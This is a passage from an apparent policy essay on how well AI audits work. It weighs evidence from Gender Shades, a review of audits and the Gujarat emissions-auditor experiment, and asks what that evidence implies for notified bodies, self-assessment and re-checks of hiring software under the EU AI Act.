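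These results fit *Gender Shades* well, but they favour auditors who work in public, because the review by Birhane and colleagues relies on documented consequences. A consulting firm might persuade ten clients to fix their software and be unable to mention any of them. The review also does not give the share of audits that led to change, and without a comparison group it could not establish whether an audit caused a change that followed it.

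*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) gives a more optimistic summary of the same review, saying it shows that audits outside universities "often result in significant sanctions and changes". Its example is the British data protection authority's fine against TikTok for misusing children's data. Birhane and colleagues call such effects fairly uncommon in their review. Both works warn of "audit-washing", in which a company uses an audit to look accountable without becoming so.

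No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned companies or AI systems to an audit or certificate and then measured what changed. The 2019 follow-up to *Gender Shades* is still about the best evidence on the effects of AI audits.

### How far the results apply to the AI Act

The Gujarat experiment is most relevant to notified bodies, which providers normally choose and pay, as the factories did their auditors. The Act comes closest to random assignment in its procedure for systems under the AI Office, where the Commission chooses the notified body. The provider still pays, however, and the Act has no equivalent of the bonus for accuracy.

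A bonus for accuracy would also be hard to design, because AI systems are harder to measure than chimney gases. The Gujarat limit for soot and dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings. Velden measured a 2.5-point gap between women and men, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. If an inspector repeated the test on a new sample of the same size, the two results could differ by about 4 points by chance alone. With a limit of 5 points, an honest assessor could easily look dishonest. Error rates for the stadium cameras would be easier to re-check, because an inspector can easily run thousands more photographs through the system.

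Providers of hiring software and most other systems in Annex III do their own assessments, so there is no outside auditor to assign or pay differently. A provider has at least as strong a motive to report a good result as Gujarat's auditors had. But it has less need to lie, because it can choose a lenient limit or a flattering measure, as IBM did with its confidence threshold. Under internal control, IBM would have recorded its 3.5% figure in the assessment file.

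European authorities could adopt re-checks more easily than any other part of the Gujarat package. They could retest a random sample of hiring programs each year, which would catch invented results but not lenient limits. Re-checks would work only if providers expected a penalty. Gujarat's regulator had cut off electricity or water to about 10% of the factories in the year before the experiment, whereas New York has enforced its law on hiring software so weakly that employers have had little to fear.

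*Gender Shades* depended on conditions that are mostly missing under the Act. Anyone could rent the face-analysis programs, one test set suited all of them, and customers could see which competitor did better. A hiring program usually runs inside an employer's own systems, and the accuracy figures in the EU database will come from each provider's own data. An authority could recreate some of the pressure on providers by running all the hiring programs on the same applications and publishing each provider's results. It would have to keep the applications secret and change the tasks each year, or providers might fix only what they expected it to test.

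Neither study provides much evidence about audits of an organisation, such as the check of the quality management system under Article 17. Raji and colleagues cite research from Australia and Malaysia in which companies paid more of their taxes after auditors examined their internal procedures as well as their accounts. That is mildly encouraging for Article 17, but a tax authority knows fairly well what a company owes, and nobody has a comparable figure for how much discrimination should remain in a hiring program.

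The authorities enforcing the Act could produce better evidence. If they chose at random which providers to inspect first, they could later compare the error rates of inspected and uninspected systems. The main obstacle may be the small number of providers. The Gujarat experiment had 473 factories in two regions, whereas a single European country may have only a few dozen providers of hiring software. Several countries would have to run the experiment together and agree on a test beforehand.
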